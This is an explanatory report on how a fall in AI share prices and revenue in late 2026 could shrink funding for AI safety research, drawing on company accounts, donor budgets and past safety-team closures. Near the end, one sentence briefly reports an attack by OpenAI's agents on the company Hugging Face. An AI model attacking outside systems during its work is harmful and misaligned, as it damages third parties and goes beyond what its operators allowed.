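# Exposure of AI Safety Funding to an AI Market Downturn

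## How a fall in AI share prices can reach safety research

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study why models behave in ways their makers did not intend, and draft rules for the companies that build them. Customers pay for only a little of this work. AI companies, wealthy donors, start-up investors and governments fund the rest, and much of that money comes from the AI industry itself or from fortunes that rise and fall with technology shares. An AI market downturn, meaning a lasting fall in AI share prices, private investment in AI or AI companies' revenue growth, could therefore shrink research budgets even if the need for the research stayed the same.

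### Who pays, and how a market fall reaches them

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them), employ safety researchers and give them computing time. A company that spends more than it earns covers the gap by selling shares or borrowing. When its share price falls, each new share raises less money and lenders tend to charge higher interest. Managers then look for savings and can move staff and computing time from safety work to products that sell. A company with large profits from another business, as Google has from advertising, can maintain its safety budget through the same fall.

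Donors pay for much of the safety research done outside AI companies. Many of them made their money in technology shares or cryptocurrency, and some have put part of it into foundations. A foundation commonly spends a set share of its assets each year (its payout rate), so a fall in its assets lowers its next budget. It then renews fewer expiring grants or makes them smaller. Donors who have not yet given their money away can delay giving until prices recover.

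Venture investors fund start-ups that sell safety tools or testing services. Most of these companies lose money and need to raise more every year or two. Investors value a private company partly by comparing it with listed ones, and they hope to sell their stake when it lists, so a fall in the stock market leads them to offer less or wait. The start-up then has only its runway, the number of months it can operate on its remaining cash, and it usually has to lay off staff well before the runway ends.

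Governments fund safety research through university grants and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. When markets fall, governments collect less tax on capital gains and company profits, and finance ministries look for cuts in the next budget. But governments can borrow, and some raise spending in a recession, so share prices affect public research funding only loosely.

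A fall in one company's share price can reduce several sources of safety funding at once. Anthropic employs safety researchers, and some of its founders and staff have pledged shares to charity, so a collapse in its stock would strain the company's budget and reduce the value of those donations. An estimate that assumes only one source can fail at a time will underestimate the worst case.

### Four kinds of downturn

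People use "crash" for several events that hurt different funders. A fall in listed shares hurts donors who hold them. A shortage of private funding hurts start-ups and any frontier company that still depends on investors' money. A revenue shortfall shrinks the companies' own budgets. The failure of one company hurts whoever relied on it, and can happen even in a rising market. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its founders' grants stopped, though, cryptocurrencies and technology shares had also fallen heavily.

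These events often happen together, but they need not, as the autumn of 2026 showed. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK in *NVIDIA Lost $2.75T in 45 Days, Then Shares Surged 31%* (2026). Three days later its shares closed at little more than half their October peak. The strongest companies could still raise money while share prices were falling. Anthropic raised $81.34 billion during the sell-off in the largest stock market listing ever, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meanwhile, was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Brussels Times relayed in *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks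 stumble*.

### Pass-through and delay

To compare the routes one needs a common measure. Pass-through is the percentage fall in safety spending for each one per cent fall in the wealth or revenue that pays for it:

pass-through = (percentage fall in safety spending) ÷ (percentage fall in the payer's wealth or revenue)

If a foundation's assets fall by 40 per cent and it cuts its safety grants by 10 per cent, the pass-through is 0.25.

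A pass-through of zero means that the payer absorbs the whole loss, and a pass-through of 1 means that safety work shrinks by the same percentage as the payer's resources. Pass-through can also exceed 1. Suppose a company's revenue falls by 10 per cent while its rent and computing contracts stay fixed. If managers save money by cutting work that brings in no revenue, and the safety team shrinks by 30 per cent, the pass-through is 3.

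The share of a foundation's losses that passes through to its budget depends on the year in which it is measured. Some foundations base each year's budget on the average value of their assets over the past three years. If such a foundation's assets drop from 100 to 60 and stay there, the average in the first year is 86.7, so the budget falls by about 13 per cent and the pass-through is one third. The pass-through rises to two thirds in the second year, and the budget falls by the full 40 per cent only in the third. A grantee that looked only at the first year would wrongly conclude that the foundation had shielded it from most of the loss.

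Companies can react much faster, since managers can close a team or reassign its computing time within weeks. A funding shortage affects start-ups when they next need to raise money, which may be in two months or in twenty. Governments adjust spending with their budget cycle. Slower funders are less exposed to a short slump, because prices may recover before they reset their budgets. But their cuts can also come late, so steady funding in the year after a crash is little evidence that it will hold the following year.

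### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy with technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October 2026. That day, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026), in The Straits Times, described the AI trade as "very much alive". The index lost 1,421 points on 5 November as high valuations and a possible slowdown in data-centre building worried investors, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*. On 20 November it lost another 5.3 per cent, according to CBS News's *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026). By then it was 18 per cent below the record and had lost about $8.7 trillion in market value, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq's gains for the year*.

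*Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) attributed the selloff to tightening credit, doubts that AI spending could last, and elections in which voters backed moratoriums on data centres. Inflation and the prospect of another rise in American interest rates added to the pressure. During trading on 25 November, the Nasdaq-100, a narrower index of large companies, fell to about 20 per cent below its October record before recovering most of that day's loss (*Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide*, The Business Times, 2026).

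Nvidia's shares fell much further than the index, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November amid a scandal, and on 20 November Reuters reported that American regulators were examining the company's accounts. The board reinstated Huang on 22 November, and the next day the shares rose 31 per cent, recovering about a third of what they had lost since October.

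Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. It closed 17 per cent up that day, then fell with the rest of the market. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares first dropped below the offer price on 24 November and reached their low the next day. They then rose for seven sessions in a row. They gained 37 per cent in the week to 4 December, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

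| | Starting point | Low | Latest price found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 27,599.79 (record close, 6 October) | 22,618 (close, 20 November) | 24,186.78 (close, 4 December), 12% below the record |
| Nvidia | $239.24 (record close, 6 October) | $125.53 (close, 20 November) | $165.05 (close, 23 November), 31% below the record; the shares fell 7.8% on 4 December |
| Anthropic | $83.00 (offer price, 19 November) | $73.85 (during trading, 25 November) | $126.00 (close, 4 December), 52% above the offer price |

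AI shares diverged sharply on Friday 4 December. After the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia fell 7.8 per cent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12.2 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, lost 9.5 per cent. Meta fell only 0.3 per cent, and Anthropic rose 4.1 per cent to a record. An analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* took this as a sign that demand was shifting between AI companies rather than collapsing. If he is right, a bad quarter at one frontier company may coincide with a good one at another, and their safety budgets could move in opposite directions.

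James Reilly of the consultancy Capital Economics had already written on 20 November, in a note that Lichtenberg quotes, that parts of the AI ecosystem "no longer move as one". The evidence for Anthropic is limited, however, because it had traded for only eleven sessions by 4 December. It fell alongside chip shares in the first few, and part of its later rise came as the index provider MSCI added it to its world indexes, which obliges funds that track them to buy the shares. It also had no share price in October, so nobody knows how it would have performed in the first six weeks of the slide. Chip suppliers and Anthropic did diverge in this episode, but they may not in the next one.

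Cryptocurrency, the other source of many donors' wealth, gave no such relief. Bitcoin dropped to about $55,659 on 21 November, according to The National (2026), and fell below $50,000 on 4 December, its lowest in more than two years, as dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* reported. Some of the fall had separate causes, including a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in late October and new doubts about the cryptography that protects digital coins, but the cause makes little difference to a donor whose fortune is in bitcoin. A safety group's exposure therefore depends on which assets its own funders hold, and the average AI share is a poor guide to it.

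### The warning of 2024

In 2024 a warning about Nvidia's share price circulated among effective altruists, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and whose donors have long supported AI safety. The shares had fallen by about 60 per cent in 2022, so another halving would not have been unusual. The warning put the chance of Nvidia losing more than half its value within twelve months at roughly 15 per cent, based on option prices that implied swings of about 60 per cent a year. Some readers objected that an option's delta (the amount its price moves when the share moves by a dollar) pointed to about 5 per cent. But delta is not quite a probability, and it considerably understates the chance of a large fall in a volatile share, so the higher figure was the better reading of the prices. Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 per cent between 6 October and 20 November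 2026.

The next step in the argument concerned donors, many of whom held AI-related shares, including old stakes in Meta and private stakes in Anthropic. A crash in AI shares would probably coincide with falls in other shares and cryptocurrency, and donors' capital might halve. Funding would tighten, though probably by less than in 2023, after FTX collapsed, and anyone running a safety organisation was advised to have a plan ready. According to the same warning, the field's reputation would also suffer. People who had called for caution about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new policy would be harder to pass for some years. Cuts and bad press would lower morale, which would make both worse.

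At the prices of 4 December 2026, the prediction about cryptocurrency has held up, as has the prediction of a common fall for chip shares. The private stakes in Anthropic rose instead, and now have a public price above the offer price. It is too early to tell whether grants will shrink, because foundations adjust slowly. The prediction about the field's reputation is even harder to check after two months. One small sign against it is that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that safety concerns would delay the training of its next large model by six weeks, though the MSCI news came the same day.

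The warning came with a consolation. If AI shares crashed because AI was advancing or spreading more slowly than investors had hoped, dangerous systems would probably arrive later, so safety researchers would have less money but more time. This applies only if slower progress or adoption caused the crash. Higher interest rates, a scandal at one company or tighter credit can reduce donors' wealth just as much without slowing the technology. Nvidia's shares, for example, reached their November low three days after the company reported that its quarterly sales had doubled.

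## How much safety research the AI companies do and pay for

Donors publish lists of their grants, so anyone can add them up, but outsiders have to estimate a frontier company's safety spending because its payroll and computing bill also cover commercial work. They can count the company's safety staff or safety papers, or work from its accounts. The estimates can differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because people define safety work differently and some leave out computing time.

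### Staff

An overview of safety funding that circulated among effective altruists in 2023 estimated company spending from staff numbers. It started from guesses at the size of each company's safety team: 5 to 20 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a start-up. Multiplying by the median salary, then roughly doubling the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and other overheads, gave a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate covered only research on the risks of advanced AI, up to human extinction, and excluded work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs.

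The overview also counted about $85 million of grants in 2022 from the three main donor funds that remained after FTX collapsed, and about $13 million a year from universities and smaller donors. On those figures, the companies provided about a quarter of the field's funding, with a range of 16 to 36 per cent.

These numbers all date from before 2025, and both sides of the comparison have since grown several times over. Anthropic had 164 employees in the overview. It had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022. It gave $409 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that raises money for safety projects. The 2025 figure is slightly broader because it includes a fund for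 global catastrophic risks in general.

The 2023 guesses imply that 6 to 24 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on safety. At that share, Anthropic would now employ 320 to 1,270 safety researchers and spend $190 million to $760 million a year on them, using the overview's figure of $600,000 per person. The share has probably fallen, because Anthropic now has nearly 12,000 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year, and it needs far more engineers and salespeople than it did in 2023. But even at 3 per cent, it would employ about 160 safety researchers and spend $95 million a year on them, three times the old total for all four companies.

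The main source of error is the definition of a safety researcher. The overview credited OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and treated this as a contribution to safety. But the technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to be commercial products. Counting everyone who works on it gives a much larger safety team than counting only people who study deception or loss of control. The figure of $600,000 per person is also out of date and probably too low. Anthropic's operating costs other than computing and infrastructure are about $4 million a year per employee, though much of that is unrelated to pay.

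### Papers

Counting papers avoids guessing at team sizes and salaries. The counter gathers the safety papers published in a given year, sorts them by the authors' employers, and calculates the companies' share. The counter must decide which papers are about safety, though, and two careful people can disagree about, say, a paper on making a model harder to trick.

Selective publication distorts the result more. Companies can withhold work that would help competitors or attackers, and they have reasons to publish work that reflects well on them. Joint papers with universities can be counted as either company or university work. The method also counts a short theoretical note the same as an experiment that used thousands of chips. It therefore probably understates the companies' share of spending, because they are best placed to run expensive experiments.

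Paper counts have two further weaknesses for tracking a downturn. Papers that appear in 2027 will mostly come from work that companies funded in 2026, so a cut would show up late. AI tools are also changing how much one researcher can produce. Anthropic has reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. If similar tools speed up research, the number of papers could rise while a safety team shrinks. The tools also weaken the staff method, because they move some of the cost of research from salaries to computing.

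### Spending, including computing time

Anthropic is the first independent frontier company to publish its accounts. It filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

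From January to September, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating costs of $34.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of those costs, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That category covers both training models and running them for customers, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on research, or on safety research in particular. Anthropic also pools its chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and assigns them wherever they are most productive, so safety experiments compete with paying customers for the same chips.

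Anthropic's computing bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), or $39.6 billion at an annual rate. One per cent of that is about $400 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025. The share of computing spending that goes to safety therefore matters more than headcount.

| Assumption about Anthropic in late 2026 | What it covers | Cost per year |
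|---|---|---|
| 3% of staff work on safety | 159 people | $95 million |
| 6% of staff | 318 people | $191 million |
| 24% of staff | 1,272 people | $763 million |
| 1% of computing goes to safety | Part of a $39.6 billion bill | $396 million |
| 5% of computing | Part of the same bill | $1.98 billion |

The donors in Manifund's digest expected to give about $1.6 billion in 2026, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. That total overstates AI safety funding, because some money is counted twice as it passes through two funds, and Coefficient Giving's part also covers other catastrophic risks. Anthropic's safety spending could make up between 6 per cent of the donors' and Anthropic's combined total (if 3 per cent of its staff and none of its computing go to safety) and over 60 per cent (if 24 per cent of its staff and 5 per cent of its computing do).

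A mid-range guess of 6 per cent of staff and 1 per cent of computing gives about $590 million, or roughly a quarter of the field's spending. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent as much, the three companies would pay for about half the field. The assumption that they do is the weakest step, since OpenAI publishes no accounts and Google DeepMind's costs are included in Alphabet's. Still, about half is more plausible for 2026 than the quarter that the 2023 method gives, mainly because computing has become such a large expense.

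### Where a company's safety budget comes from

A frontier company can pay its researchers with money from customers, from investors or from a parent's other businesses. Anthropic has so far relied mostly on customers. It had raised $141.1 billion by 30 September and still held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, so it had spent only about $9 billion more than it had earned since its founding.

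Sales can weaken quickly, however. Many of Anthropic's customers pay for the amount of text and code its models process, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, so they can spend less next month without cancelling anything. Revenue rose by about 145 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 47 per cent from the second to the third. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) also reported this slowdown. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

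The net loss of $104 billion for the nine months looks far more alarming but is a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay researchers. About $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became worth more to their holders, and accounting rules record that as a loss. A fall in the valuation would be recorded as a gain, so a company with such notes outstanding can report better results in a crash, just as raising money becomes harder.

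Anthropic has large cash reserves, which would hold their value if share prices fell. Its purchase and lease contracts, nearly all for computing, require $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September, a little more than half of its cash and short-term investments. The contracts require $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. The November listing raised $81.34 billion, part of which went to existing shareholders who sold. Even if Anthropic had received all of it and put it towards the contracts along with all its September reserves, it would still need about $55 billion a year from sales to meet them. That is roughly four-fifths of its revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. Without growth or fresh capital, wages and everything else would have to come out of the remaining fifth.

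Many of these contracts are also hard to escape. Anthropic must pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If customers left, managers could let the short-term rentals lapse, but they would then have to consider cutting staff, including safety staff, so pass-through could exceed 1. Safety researchers could get more computing time, however, because chips that Anthropic had already paid for would stand idle and using them for safety experiments would cost almost nothing extra. A slump in demand might leave a smaller safety team with more machines per person, at least until the company found a way to sublet them.

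Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some room to protect safety work from shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, and a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore cannot vote in managers who would close the safety teams. But the structure does not oblige the founders to spend any particular sum on safety, and thezvi read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Anthropic must also still pay its lenders and cloud providers, and if the share price falls, staff paid partly in shares may ask for more of their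 pay in cash.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can draw on their parents' advertising income, which protects them from a shortage of venture capital and from doubts about one AI company's sales. On 4 December, when news of OpenAI's missed target hit chip shares, Alphabet fell only 2.2 per cent and Meta hardly moved. The German market report *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) attributes this to Google's broader AI business and to Meta's use of its data centres mainly for itself. But one day's share prices are weak evidence about research budgets. Advertisers spend less in a recession, so a downturn that spread beyond AI would hurt these companies too. A parent that can afford to keep a research team could still cut it to pay a larger dividend or reduce the laboratory's costs.

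The routes also overlap. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it, and Google and Amazon have also invested in it. If one of these companies decided to spend less on AI, it might cut its own laboratory's budget and be a less generous partner to Anthropic in the same year.

### OpenAI's revenue shortfall

Estimates of OpenAI's revenue fell by $20 billion within ten days, with no matching fall in its sales. On 29 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), written for Axios, reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion.

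Reports differ on the source of the error. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure to investors, mainly to try to compare itself directly with Anthropic. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI does not. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead says investors arrived at the figure by taking a $40 billion base from August and adding the 70 per cent growth that OpenAI later told them about. The accounts are consistent if the $40 billion already included sales that OpenAI normally leaves out, because growing 70 per cent to reach $50 billion implies a starting point of about $29 billion.

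On 3 December Meghan Bobrowsky and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. Their sources blamed much of the shortfall on a lacklustre reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

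These sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*). The starting figure is reliable, however, because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in a November interview that the company had ended the third quarter close to $50 billion. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, a spokesperson pointed to growth in advertising and business sales and did not dispute the November figure.

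OpenAI's revenue was flat between September and November on a consistent measure, although comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would suggest a 29 per cent fall. Revenue was, however, lower than OpenAI had planned. This matters for safety budgets because a fast-growing company hires and signs contracts based on its forecasts, so a missed forecast can lead to cuts even when revenue has not fallen. For such a company, pass-through makes sense only if the shortfall is measured against the plan. If a company's revenue were 20 per cent below its outlook and it cut planned safety spending by 10 per cent, the pass-through would be 0.5.

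OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it does not need to cut anything immediately. But its position is weaker than Anthropic's, because it loses far more money on lower revenue and has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Investors have also become more cautious. According to Bloomberg, the company was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier seeking $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion. The target valuation fell by about a tenth and the target amount by at least a third, which suggests that a funding round can shrink much faster than a company's valuation.

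### Grants, computing time and access for outsiders

Frontier companies also pay for research by others, but the sums are small compared with their own costs. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. The fund gave out most of the money in 2024 and 2025 and last announced grantees in December 2025. It now plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects", which suggests it is winding down. The grants stopped well before the October sell-off, so falling share prices cannot be the reason.

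Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million that Britain's AI Security Institute runs alongside charitable donors. The fund does not publish how much each backer gave, and part of the total is government money. Google DeepMind, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and several other funders together offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of groups of interacting AI systems, in a call that closed in August 2026. Mercor, which supplies experts to train AI models, promised $5 million in September for researchers in America and Britain.

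These four funds together total less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 alone, and companies did not provide all of that money. Anthropic has promised a larger sum, $200 million, to study economic change with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), but research on jobs and growth falls outside most definitions of AI safety.

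On 13 October 2026 Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. This is worth $50 million a year at Nvidia's valuation, but probably costs Nvidia less to provide. The effect of a downturn on the gift depends on its terms. If Nvidia promised a fixed number of chip-hours, researchers could run the same experiments whatever happened to prices. With a fixed sum, they could run more if a glut made chips cheaper to rent. The gift also does not pay salaries, so a research group that lost its grants could have computing time but no staff to use it.

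Some outside evaluators test frontier companies' models for a fee, and a company that is cutting costs can decline to renew the contract. Several donors avoid depending on AI companies for money. The Astralis Foundation, for instance, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund.

Researchers who refuse company money still need the companies' cooperation for some work. They need no permission for theoretical work, policy research or experiments on models that anyone can download. They can also buy access to question a released model, like any customer, and Mercor's fund covers such costs. But they need a company's consent to test a model before release, run it with its safeguards switched off, study the internal workings of a model the company keeps private, or inspect the company's security. The donor Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million towards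 a prize for the first inspections that frontier companies carry out on one another, which requires at least two companies to agree to take part.

Anthropic has said it will host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Hosting them takes staff time and computing power that could go to customers, so a company short of either has a reason to offer less access. A donor can take over a grant for outside research if a company stops paying for it, but only the company can give outsiders access to its unreleased models.

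## What happened to safety teams when companies came under pressure

Since 2022, large technology companies have closed or broken up at least eight teams that worked on AI safety or ethics, and OpenAI denies press reports of a ninth closure. Only Twitter was plainly short of money at the time; the other companies were profitable or could easily raise capital. Managers at those companies mostly wanted to release products faster than a rival or simplify the organisation, and sometimes had fallen out with the team's staff.

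A downturn would affect these causes differently. A company that runs short of money cuts more. Competition could ease if every company slowed down, or intensify if they had to fight over fewer customers. Reorganisations and disputes happen in good years and bad, so a forecast should treat the losses they cause as a background rate that continues regardless of share prices.

### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

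The technology industry's worst recent year for layoffs was 2023, when about 430,000 people lost their jobs, according to figures from the job tracker TrueUp cited in CafeF's *Hơn 200.000 nhân sự công nghệ mất việc do cơn sốt AI* (2026). Around that time, companies closed teams that studied bias, privacy and harm to users. The staff estimates in the previous section exclude such work, but these teams are the closest precedent for what happens to safety staff during broad layoffs.

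In September 2022 Meta closed its responsible innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other specialists who advised product managers on the harm new features might do. The company's quarterly revenue had just fallen for the first time, by 1 per cent, but it still made a $6.7 billion profit that quarter. A spokesperson said the work would continue in other teams, though Meta did not guarantee the team's members new jobs. Two months later Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13 per cent of its staff.

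Twitter was in far worse financial trouble. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022, partly with about $13 billion of debt that Twitter had to service. It was already losing money, and advertisers were leaving. On 4 November he dismissed about half of its 7,500 staff, saying he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. All but one member of the small machine-learning ethics team reportedly lost their jobs. The team had examined Twitter's algorithms for bias and published the results, including a finding that automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over black ones. The trust and safety department, which moderates content, lost only about 15 per cent of its staff, according to Yoel Roth, who ran it.

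Microsoft also announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023, a little under 5 per cent of its staff, though its latest quarterly profit was $16.4 billion. The same month it announced a new investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion. Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven, whom Microsoft dismissed in March 2023.

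At the previous section's figure of $600,000 per person, those seven cost about $4 million a year, or 0.04 per cent of the reported OpenAI investment, so competition is a better explanation than saving money. Reporters obtained a recording of a meeting after the reorganisation in which a vice-president told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it had added staff in such roles over the years.

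Meta broke up another team, Responsible AI, in November 2023, when its quarterly profit had more than doubled from a year earlier to $11.6 billion. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. They kept their salaries, and Meta said they would continue to support responsible development. But a researcher who joins a product group may spend much less time on safety, and the company's headcount would not show the change.

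### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the new superalignment team that would do the work.

OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of only the computing it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 by 2027, the team's 20 units would be 5 per cent of the total by 2027. The promise could mean that the team would have 20 units available throughout the four years, or that it would get the equivalent of 20 units used for one year, spread over four. On the second reading, the team would get 5 units a year, little more than 1 per cent of the total by the end.

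The team seems to have received far less than it expected. People familiar with its work told Fortune in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that it never came close to getting 20 per cent. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* also reports his complaint that safety culture had come second to "shiny products". Sutskever left at the same time. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

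OpenAI's safety team had to compete for scarce chips with colleagues who trained new models and served customers, even though the company was not short of money. Press reports put its annualised revenue at $1.6 billion in late 2023 and $3.4 billion by June 2024. Fast growth can make this competition worse, because serving more customers takes more chips.

An internal dispute also played a part. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed a member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document about safety with outside researchers.

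Much of the expertise stayed in the field. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, who took over alignment research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and OpenAI's safety lead, Lilian Weng, left in November and later joined another start-up, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. They left while rivals were hiring. If several frontier companies cut jobs at once, the people affected would have fewer places to go, so the field would probably lose more expertise in a slump than it did in the boom years.

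### OpenAI and Meta since late 2024

OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. The company had raised $6.6 billion three weeks earlier. In early 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven members were moved to other teams, but gave no reason.

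In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research manager. The arrangement can bring safety researchers closer to the models they study. It also means that a manager responsible for both research and safety decides who gets the chips when both groups want them.

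At the end of that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. OpenAI, which was preparing for a stock market listing, had described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

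The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. In both, senior staff in existing teams take charge of separate subjects, such as biological risk and cyberattacks. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but thought the real loss was that no single team still had an overview of all the risks. The preparedness team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, stayed to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves.

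OpenAI could easily have paid for a separate team. Its annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), although the August figure probably included sales that OpenAI normally leaves out. It had also just spent nearly $7 billion buying back shares, enough to pay more than 11,000 researchers $600,000 each for a year.

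The same report describes turnover at OpenAI well beyond safety. The chief revenue officer was leaving after less than a year, the former chief operating officer had gone, and the former head of the applications business had moved to a part-time advisory role. Safety staff therefore lost managers and teams during a wider reshuffle of the company.

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, which the three called a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak said managers had objected to their contact with outside safety groups, including METR, a nonprofit that had helped investigate a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software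 company Hugging Face. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, which she had once needed for her work.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but neither side blamed a lack of money. The effects may also extend beyond the three researchers, who said their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking up or working with outside groups.

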